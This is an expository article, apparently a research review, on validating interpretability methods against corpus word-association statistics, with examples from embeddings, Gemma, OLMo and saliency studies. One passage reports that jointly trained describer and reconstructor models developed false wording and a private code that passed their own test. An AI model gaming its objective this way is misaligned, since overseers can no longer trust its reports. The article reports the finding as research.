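so each pair of terms is a multiple of the wave's value at month m, with the same multiplier for every month. The wave therefore keeps its shape. The yearly waves have the largest eigenvalues because the scores fall off smoothly with the interval. Faster waves have smaller ones and bend the circle in further dimensions. In the seasons example, spring and autumn are slightly raised and summer and winter slightly lowered, which gives the circle the shape of a saddle.

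If the scores fall off exponentially, the amplitude of the wave with n cycles per year is proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ sets how slowly the scores fall off. Karkada and colleagues estimate σ from the text, so the theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves as well as the circle.

### How well the prediction matches trained models

Karkada and colleagues built word embeddings from 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and took activations from Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. They prompted Gemma with "The month of the year is" followed by each month's name. The months formed a circle in the right order in both the embeddings and the activations. The years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve with ripples, as the theory predicts for a sequence with two ends.

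The match with the word embeddings is less surprising than it looks, because Karkada and colleagues calculated the embeddings directly from the matrix instead of training them word by word. The comparison mainly tests whether the months' scores depend only on the interval between them. Gemma is a more demanding test because nobody built it from a table of pair counts. But that comparison relies on plots, and any theory in which neighbouring months are similar would predict some kind of loop. The relative sizes of the waves are a more distinctive prediction, though the theory usually gets the absolute sizes wrong because the real matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

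"May" lies off the circle in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when they determined the circle's plane. In Gemma, it is also off the circle when the prompt is only the month's name, but the distortion fades when the prompt makes clear that it is a month. Years such as 1735 and 1835 have similar activations because Gemma processes each digit as a separate token. A table of word-pair scores can't account for the effect of the prompt or of splitting years into digits.

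### Deleting the months' own co-occurrences

If pairs of months produced the circle, deleting their co-occurrences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe this as removing every sentence that contains two months, but they changed the matrix rather than the text. They set every entry for a pair of months to zero, the value for independent words, and calculated new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months, again without "May", still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their embeddings closely matched the deleted scores.

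The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". An invented six-word example shows how such differences can restore a deleted association. December and January each have a score of 1 with "ski" and −1 with "beach". July and August have the opposite scores, and every other score is zero, including those between months. If an embedding can hold only one number per word, the best choice gives 0.59 to December and January and −0.59 to July and August. The dot product of December and January is then 0.35, although the score between them is zero.

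This result depends on the embedding having a limited number of dimensions. With enough dimensions, the vectors for words and their neighbours could reproduce every entry, including the zeros. With fewer, the embedding keeps only the strongest patterns in the whole matrix, and seasonality is one of them because it affects so many words. The deleted block has 144 entries out of 625 million. The eigenvalue of the seasonal pattern grows with the number of seasonal words, but the deleted block stays the same size, so deleting it hardly changes the pattern.

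Karkada and colleagues tested this explanation with small matrices that contained only the months and a few helper words. With all scores between months still at zero, ten seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not, since they hardly vary with the season. With more helper words, the error shrank roughly as one over the square root of their number. The researchers picked the seasonal words by how well their embeddings lined up with the months, so this test shows that the words carry enough information about the season to order the months, but not how much a language model relies on them.

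The deletion experiment did not use a language model. Deleting real sentences would also weaken the indirect signal, because a sentence that mentions December and January may also mention skiing. There is some evidence that the result holds for real text. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Chiang and colleagues, who removed all sentences containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen" from a corpus. Word embeddings trained on the remaining text still completed analogies with these words accurately.

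This is a serious problem for any check that compares word pairs one at a time. If a method correctly shows that a model represents December and January as similar, but their corpus score is zero, the comparison would count the result as an error. One remedy is to compute the corpus score from a reconstruction of the matrix that uses only its leading eigenvectors, since this includes the indirect signal. The number of eigenvectors is a free choice, so the researcher has to fix it before looking at the method's scores.

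The problem is worst for claims about similar representations and affects claims about the next token less. If "York" never followed "New", training would lower the probability of "York" as the next word each time "New" appeared, however many neighbours the two words shared.

### Hierarchies from the same statistic

A similar argument applies to categories. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) start from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree, with "bird" and "fish" under "animal". They find that the average matrix entry falls roughly exponentially with the distance between two words in the tree. In their small example tree of organisms, the fitted score is about 0.57 for a category and its direct member, 0.17 for siblings such as "bird" and "fish", and 0.01 for words on different branches, such as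 "bird" and "flower".

The eigenvectors of such a matrix correspond to the branches of the tree. If a vector is positive for all animals and equally negative for all plants, multiplying it by the matrix keeps the animals positive, because each animal is closer to other animals than to plants. "Organism", the root, is equally close to both and stays at zero. The first eigenvector has the same sign for every word, and the next separates animals from plants. Eigenvectors that split these branches further, such as birds from fish, have smaller eigenvalues because they involve fewer words.

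Nava and Wyart tested this on 15-word WordNet trees, sampling up to 5,000 trees for each root word. They measured how much the theory's leading eigenvectors overlapped with those of real representations. The overlap was clearly greater than with shuffled words, both for word embeddings and for Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. Shuffling is a lenient baseline because it destroys every relation between the words, so almost any sensible measure of similarity would do better.

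Their other test bears more directly on interpretability. Park and colleagues found that a model's vector for "bird" is roughly its vector for "animal" plus a part at right angles to it. They argued that this arrangement is useful because it lets a model change the kind of animal without changing whether something is an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in embeddings that they computed from their fitted formula alone, so the pattern is not evidence of a mechanism specific to hierarchies. Such a mechanism could still exist, since Nava and Wyart did not change Gemma's training text.

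### Text with a known bigram rule

In synthetic text, the researcher sets the true statistics, so the only unknown is what the model learned. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Markov*, trained small transformers on strings of zeros and ones in which a 0 is followed by a 1 with probability p, and a 1 is followed by a 0 with probability q. This bigram rule is a first-order Markov chain, meaning that the next symbol depends only on the current one. The overall share of ones is p/(p + q).

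A transformer with one layer can represent the rule exactly, but it often failed to learn it. Instead, it ignored the current symbol and always predicted the overall share of ones:

| p and q | Model | Predicted probability of 1 after 0 | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.3 | one layer, tied weights | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | one layer, tied weights | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | one layer, separate weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
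| 0.5 and 0.8 | two or more layers | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The failure occurs only when the model uses the same weights for embedding and unembedding and p + q is greater than 1, which means that the symbols tend to alternate. Makkuva and colleagues proved that the loss then has a local minimum where the model predicts the plain token frequencies, so no small change to the weights lowers the loss. A likely reason is that the dot product of a vector with itself is never negative. With tied weights, the direct path can therefore make a symbol more likely to repeat but not less likely, and here repeating is the wrong prediction. With separate weights, this point is not a minimum, and training can move past it.

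The failure would be hard to see in the loss. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the stuck model's loss is 0.666, and the best possible loss is 0.619. Models with two or more layers also paused at the loss for plain frequencies before learning the rule, so a snapshot from that stage would lack the bigram statistic too. A behavioural score does show the failure, because the stuck model makes the same prediction after 0 as after 1.

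Associations across a gap were harder to learn. Makkuva and colleagues made each symbol depend on the symbol two places back, much as "door" depends on the earlier word "knocked" in "knocked on his door". Models of every depth they tried, with tied or separate weights, predicted symbols from token frequencies instead. The models learned the rule only when the researchers limited how far back attention could reach. A one-layer model learned it with a window of up to about 50 symbols but not with one of 100, and deeper models needed narrower windows. Models of real language clearly do learn such associations, so the result is a reason for caution about small synthetic experiments as much as about transformers.

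A model can also follow a bigram rule that its weights don't contain, by working the rule out from the current text. According to *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), two attention layers are enough to do this. Layers like these can predict "Dalloway" after "Mrs" when the pair has appeared earlier in a story. If an experiment plants a word pair in the training text, the test prompts should therefore not contain that pair, because the model could copy it from the prompt.

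### Planting associations and checking whether a method finds them

Several recent studies plant known facts in data and check what a method recovers, though the data is often not text. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) plants 16,384 known directions in artificial activations, trains sparse autoencoders on those activations and compares the learned features with the planted directions. In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026) generate numerical data from a known hierarchy and find that linear probes can recover its hidden variables from a trained network.

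Building known facts into the data can reveal when a method passes its own test but produces false descriptions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines a method in which one model describes activations in words and another reconstructs the activations from the description. On synthetic data, all five standard training runs produced some false wording that still helped the reconstruction. The two models had been trained together and shared a private code, which an independently trained reconstructor could not use nearly as well.

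*Under the Influence* (2026) changes real text to test influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a prediction. The researchers trained models with and without the documents that supported certain facts, so a good method should pick out those documents. Removing them had less effect than expected. In one corpus, 601 facts had enough support, but the full model had learned and the filtered model had not learned only 52 of them. In another corpus, this was true of 261 out of 3,221. The researchers tested the method only on these 52 and 261 facts, because they could not show that the removed documents had mattered for the others.

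*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses influence functions to find sentences that help a model learn a grammatical rule without being direct examples of it, then removes them and retrains the model from scratch. The new model has the same starting weights and data order as the old one, so the missing sentences are the only planned difference. Accuracy fell more than it did after removing random sentences, which is good evidence that the method found sentences that mattered.

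The same design would work for collocations. To change an association without changing word frequency, a researcher can swap words between sentences. In the earlier example with "strong" and "powerful", suppose the researcher exchanges the second words of 10 occurrences of "strong tea" and 10 of "powerful computer":

| Pair | Original count | Count after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| strong tea | 16 | 6 |
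| strong computer | 4 | 14 |
| powerful tea | 2 | 12 |
| powerful computer | 32 | 22 |
| Log odds ratio | 6 bits | −0.3 bits |

All four words are exactly as common as before, but the association has disappeared. The researcher then trains one model on each version, with the same starting weights and data order, and compares the change in the method's score with the change in the log odds ratio. Editing hundreds of pairs at once, by different amounts, allows many tests with the same two models. Extra runs on the original text show how much the scores vary by chance.

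Swapping also produces sentences such as "she poured a cup of strong computer", which associate "cup" with "computer" too. If "strong coffee" and "strong brew" stay in the text, a model may still connect "strong" with "tea" because "tea" is similar to "coffee" and "brew". Before judging the method, the researcher should therefore compare the two models' behavioural scores to check that the edit weakened the association.

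## Interpreting disagreement between measures, model and method

Few researchers have the resources to retrain a model on edited text. Most have a finished model, a list of corpus scores and a list of method scores. If the lists disagree, researchers have to work out whether the cause is the association measure, the model or the method.

### One ranking, four verdicts

In the earlier four-pair example, pair A resembled the two halves of a rare name, B an ordinary collocation, C two function words, and D a rare word that has to appear with a common one. Suppose an interpretability method ranks them C, B, D, A. For four pairs, Spearman's rank correlation between two rankings is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squared differences between each pair's positions.

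| Measure | Its order | Sum of squared differences | Correlation with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| G² | C, B, D, A | 0 | +1.0 |
| Dice | A, B, C, D | 14 | −0.4 |
| PMI | A, B, D, C | 18 | −0.8 |
| Conditional probability | A, D, B, C | 20 | −1.0 |

The same method scores perfectly against G² and as badly as possible against conditional probability. The example is deliberately extreme, and on real word lists some measures overlap heavily. In Gries's data on "fast" and similar adjectives, the t-score predicted more than 92% of the variation in G², so testing a method against both adds little, whereas G² and PMI differ enough to count as two separate tests.

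Choosing the measure after seeing the results also makes a lucky match more likely. Four pairs can be ranked in 24 ways. For any one measure, four of these rankings give a correlation of at least 0.8: the measure's own ranking and the three that swap two neighbours. A random ranking therefore has a 17% chance of reaching that correlation with a measure chosen in advance. If the researcher tries all four measures and keeps the best, the chance rises to 50%. Longer lists make lucky matches rarer, but they don't remove a frequency bias that the measure and the method share.

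The measure is one of many choices that affect the corpus scores. Evert and colleagues tested 20 measures on 13 corpora, with eight context sizes and four frequency thresholds. A researcher who tried every combination could pick from 8,320 sets of corpus scores. The researcher should therefore write down the measure, the counting rules, the word pairs and the result that would count against the method before looking at the method's scores. If the claim doesn't determine the measure, the researcher can choose it using half of the words and test the method on pairs made from the other half.

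### Measuring the association in the model's output

The behavioural score helps to separate a fault in the method from a gap in what the model learned. For "strong tea", a version that corresponds to PMI is

log(average probability of "tea" after "strong") − log(average probability of "tea" at all positions)

If the corpus score is a conditional probability, the first average is enough. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (2021) recommends pretrained models for estimating such associations, because they are trained to assign accurate probabilities to words in context.

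The researcher should take probabilities directly from the model's output, because asking the model whether "tea" often follows "strong" also tests its ability to answer questions about language. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that a model's answers to such questions were a worse guide to its linguistic knowledge than its probabilities. They conclude that a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

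The averages should cover many natural sentences. Suppose "tea" follows "strong" 1% of the time. A good model might give "tea" a probability of 9% in the tenth of cases where the passage is about drinks, and 0.1% everywhere else. The weighted average is about 1%, although neither probability is close to that. In general, if a model's probabilities are right in every context, their average over all occurrences of "strong" equals the conditional probability in the text. This isn't true if the researcher averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which in this example would give the equivalent of 0.16%.

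Comparing predictions one token at a time can therefore make a good model look as if it had not learned its bigrams. This may partly explain why bigram correlations were lower in the larger Pythia models. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) followed over 1,400 model snapshots through training. The models' predictions first moved towards the statistics of short word sequences, then away from them and towards those of longer sequences. Larger models moved further from the short-sequence statistics. A model whose predictions follow longer sequences may still reproduce the bigram statistics on average.

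### A case with corpus, behaviour and mechanism

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* by van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) is one of the few studies that include all three measurements. They gave models prompts such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of past-tense verbs ("was", "were") with those of present and future forms ("is", "are", "will"). The first year for which the past tense is less likely shows which year the model treats as the present.

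For the OLMo 2 models, they computed the same year from samples of the training data in two ways. One count used only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by a verb. The other used any sentence containing both a year and one of the verb forms. OLMo 2's pretraining has two stages, with different data:

| Source of the estimate | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase in the text | 2020 | 2024 |
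| Same sentence in the text | 2017 | 2023 |
| Model with 1 billion parameters | 2021 | 2023 |
| Model with 7 billion parameters | 2022 | 2024 |

The two counts disagree by three years in the first stage, although both correctly describe the text. The exact-phrase count is the better choice because it matches the prompt, which was a reason to choose it even before seeing the results. It also comes closer to both models. It fit them better than a baseline using only each verb's overall frequency, so verb frequency alone does not explain the fit.

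In the larger model, the researchers searched for a single direction in the activations that controls the tense. They found one at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22. Swapping the activations' component along this direction between two prompts usually switched the predicted tense. The same search failed in a model with random weights, so the search method alone doesn't explain the result. However, in the early layers the swap also worked with four-digit numbers that were not years, so the direction may represent something broader than dates.

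The years that the pretrained models stated did not agree with their verb tenses. When van Adrichem and colleagues had the models complete prompts such as "Story: The year is", the average answers after the second stage were 2011 for the smaller model and 2016 for the larger one. The smaller model's answers varied widely between prompts. The most common year in the second-stage data, in the phrase "In [year]", was 2010. Both models consistently answered 2023 only after fine-tuning on instructions. A researcher who had used the pretrained models' answers as the behavioural score would have concluded that they had not learned from their text when the present is, although their verb tenses showed that they had. The behavioural score therefore has to measure the association that the claim is about.

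### Tracing the source of a disagreement

Once the researcher has fixed the measure and obtained the behavioural score, they can compare all three scores. Scores should count as matching if their correlation remains after controlling for word frequency and is clearly higher than for an untrained copy of the model.

| Result | What to suspect first |
|---|---|
| Behaviour matches the corpus, but the method does not | The method misses or distorts the association |
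| Behaviour departs from the corpus | The corpus score is not the truth about this model |
| The method matches only raw pair counts | Frequency produces the method's score |
| The method matches conditional probability but not PMI | Nothing is wrong, since next-token training predicts this |
| The method matches the corpus, but behaviour does not | The method's score comes from the text it ran on, or from fitting |

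If the model's behaviour matches the corpus, the model must have the association in some form, but a low method score may still be correct for the part of the model examined. For example, a researcher who studies one attention head may find nothing because the association is in the first feedforward layer. To check, the researcher can disable the head and measure the behavioural score again. If the score hardly changes, the method was probably right to find little there, although another part of the model could have compensated for the missing head.

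Moderate correlations support this inference only weakly. If the model's behaviour correlates at 0.9 with both the corpus scores and the method, the corpus scores and the method must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. If both correlations are 0.8, the minimum is 0.28, and if both are 0.7, the corpus scores and the method need not correlate at all.

When a model's behaviour doesn't match the corpus, the corpus score still describes the text but no longer shows what a correct method should find, so the researcher should compare the method with behaviour instead. A mismatch can also come from an ordinary mistake, such as counting a substitute for the training text, counting tokens in a form the model never sees, or testing a chatbot whose later training changed its predictions. These mistakes are worth checking for before giving up on the corpus. Even a real mismatch doesn't always mean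 that the model failed to learn something. In the month-deletion experiment, for example, word embeddings recovered associations that were no longer in the table of pair scores.

If a method's scores match only raw counts, the method probably sums scores over each phrase's occurrences, and averaging them instead should remove the match. If the match remains, the scores may accurately describe something that does depend on frequency, such as which phrases get their own features in a sparse autoencoder.

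A match with conditional probability but not PMI can also arise partly because the method detects only how common the second word is. Comparing pairs that share a second word, such as "strong tea", "green tea" and "powerful tea", can distinguish this from a method that detects real associations. PMI and conditional probability always rank these pairs in the same order, because the two measures differ only by the frequency of "tea". A method that detects real associations should match that order, while one that detects only the second word's frequency will give all three pairs about the same score.

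Without the behavioural score, a researcher could mistake the last row of the table for a success, because the method matches the corpus. The method may be wrong about the model, or it may have found a real association in the weights that another part of the model cancels, as can happen with "keep … in bay". Running the method on an untrained model, or on text in which the pair doesn't occur, helps to show which explanation is right.

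### Errors that cancel

An interpretability method's score can match the corpus statistic when both are wrong about the model by the same amount. Suppose "strong tea" has a PMI of 6.6 bits in the corpus, but the model learned an association of only 3.6 bits. The researcher runs the method on passages about hot drinks, which adds 3 bits to its score and brings it to 6.6 bits. A behavioural score of 3.6 bits would reveal both errors.

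Errors can also cancel inside the model, so the behavioural score does not reveal them. An attention head might add 2 too much to the logit of "tea" while the direct path adds 2 too little, leaving the output correct. A method that correctly reports the head's contribution will then disagree with both the corpus and the behaviour, and a reader using the first row of the table would wrongly conclude that the method is at fault. Changing the head's contribution and measuring the logit can show that the report was accurate.

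Palumbo and colleagues point out that checking each internal step separately is not enough either, because small errors can build up. If an interpretation has ten steps and each is right on 95% of inputs, then in the worst case each step is wrong on a different 5%, and only half of the inputs go through all ten steps without an error.

### A correlation of 0.38 on a Latin sentence

An older study shows that a single disagreement can have many explanations. In *Text Deconvolution Saliency (TDS)*, Vanni, Ducoffe and colleagues (2018) trained networks to classify passages of text, one of them to identify which of 22 Latin authors had written a passage. These were convolutional networks, not language models, and they slid filters over the text that covered three words at a time.

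To find out which words mattered, the researchers ran the filters' responses backwards to get 128 numbers for each word, then added them up to get the word's saliency. They compared the saliency with a z-score that measured how much more often an author uses a word than chance predicts. The z-score is the same kind of association measure used for word pairs, with the author in place of the first word.

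For a sentence by the Roman historian Livy, the correlation between saliency and z-score was 0.38. Vanni and colleagues call this one of the most correlated examples in their data, and conclude that the network seems to learn more than the z-score captures. The low correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may well be true.

The saliency scores may not show what the network used. The calculation leaves out the last two layers, which turn the filters' responses into a decision about the author, so it ignores how the network weighs the evidence. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) found that the image version of this technique mostly reconstructs part of the input picture, and that the result hardly depends on which class one asks about. Their analysis covers images, so it gives reason to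 suspect that the text version has the same problem but doesn't prove it.

Better evidence comes from *From text saliency to linguistic objects* (Vanni, Corneli and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, who trained a network to recognise American presidents from their speeches. In a passage by Donald Trump, "poverty" had a high saliency, although Trump uses the word less than expected and it is typical of Lyndon Johnson. LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's answers on altered versions of a passage, also indicated that "poverty" counted against Trump. The researchers acknowledge that the original saliency cannot show whether a word counts for or against a class. When they included the final layers in the calculation, "poverty" got a slightly negative score for Trump. The disagreement came from the original saliency method, and the corpus statistic helped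 to reveal this.

A correlation of 0.38 is also not unusual for saliency methods. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared several of them on two text classifiers. The average rank correlation between methods, excluding closely related pairs, was 0.43 for an older recurrent network and 0.11 for a transformer, or 0.27 overall. These numbers are only roughly comparable with the Latin study's, because they use Kendall's coefficient, which usually gives lower values than Pearson's. Still, if saliency methods agree so little with each other, poor agreement between one of them and a z-score is weak evidence about the network.

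The z-scores also described single words, while the filters covered three at a time. In a French speech, the phrase "transformations profondes" ("profound transformations") contributed most to recognising Emmanuel Macron. The separate words have z-scores of only 1.9 and 2.9 for him, but their co-occurrence scores 4.81. In a similar English example from the later study, "many" is typical of Trump but counted against him in a passage where it followed "too", and "too many" is more typical of Barack Obama. These examples suggest that the network learned something single-word z-scores miss, though z-scores for word combinations might capture it. They are not a systematic test, because searching through many possible combinations will often turn up an explanation.

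The choice of examples makes it hard to know how common such cases are. The 2018 study presents only cases where the z-score fails and the saliency succeeds, though the researchers report finding no sentence where the opposite was true. For the 2021 study, they replaced proper names, dates and words used by only one president, to find markers that differ from those known from statistics. This lowered the network's accuracy on the American speeches from 90% to 81% and removed many of the words on which saliency and z-scores would most likely have agreed.

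The networks' accuracy is the best evidence that they learned something beyond the z-scores. Adding up the z-scores of a passage's words identified the right Latin author 84% of the time, compared with 93% for the network. The network's lead was 7 percentage points for English film reviews and 2 for French speeches. These figures don't depend on the saliency method, so they are evidence only about the model. Vanni and colleagues nevertheless cite the networks' accuracy as a reason to trust the highlighted zones, but a saliency method can highlight the wrong words even when the network is very accurate.

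Even the accuracy gap doesn't prove that the Latin network used word combinations. Adding up z-scores is a crude way to classify text, and a network could do better just by giving single words better weights. Comparing the network with a simple classifier trained on single words would show how much of the gap remains. To judge the saliency map, the researcher could compute a behavioural score by replacing one word at a time in the Livy sentence and recording how much the network's probability for Livy changes, then compare these changes with both the saliency and the z-scores.

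### Whether disagreement discredits the measures

Association measures can reverse each other's rankings, which might raise doubts about using them as a standard. Gries argues that the fault lies with some of the measures. He compares G² to a cholesterol test whose result mostly reflects blood sugar. The result may be useful to a doctor, but the test doesn't measure what it is named for. On this view, only PMI really measures association, so a conflict between G² and PMI is not a disagreement about association.

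The opposing view is that every measure is correct, because each one measures something different. All of them are calculated from the same four counts, which nobody disputes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make a similar argument about methods that divide a prediction among the parts of the input. These methods often disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 10 of 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some of the examples they explained. Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which method is correct, because the methods define importance differently. They want researchers to report the definition with the result.

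Methods that define contribution differently can give different results for the same collocation. To measure how much "Kong" contributes to a prediction about "Hong Kong", a method has to hide "Kong" and fill the gap. If it uses random words, the prediction may change a lot. If it uses words that fit the context, it will nearly always put "Kong" back, and the measured contribution will be close to zero. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the parts of the input are independent, which the words of a collocation are not.

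Gries's criticism that G² mixes frequency with association applies when a researcher uses G² to test a claim about the strength of an association. It doesn't apply to a claim about which phrases take up most of a sparse autoencoder's features, since frequency is part of that claim. Even separate measures of frequency and association don't show how widely speakers use a phrase. A researcher who wants to know that would also need the number of corpus files the phrase occurs in. Gries notes that "fast bowler" is nearly as frequent as "fast food" in the British National Corpus and has a stronger association, but "fast food" occurs in more than twice as many files.

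The dispute also matters less than the four-pair example suggests, because the measures rank two pairs differently only when the word frequencies in one pair differ from those in the other. With the word counts and corpus size fixed, every measure discussed here rises with the pair count, as long as G² and chi-squared get a minus sign for pairs that occur less often than expected. For example, if two pairs in the same corpus each have a first word that occurs 1,000 times and a second word that occurs 2,000 times, every measure ranks a pair that occurs 300 times above one that occurs 100 times.

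Researchers can test a method without depending on the choice of association measure by grouping pairs whose first words are about equally common and whose second words are too, then checking whether the method ranks the pairs in each group correctly. If the method fails, and the behavioural scores show that the model learned the right order, switching to another association measure won't improve the result. Passing is less conclusive, because a method that tracks only how often each pair occurs would also rank each group correctly.
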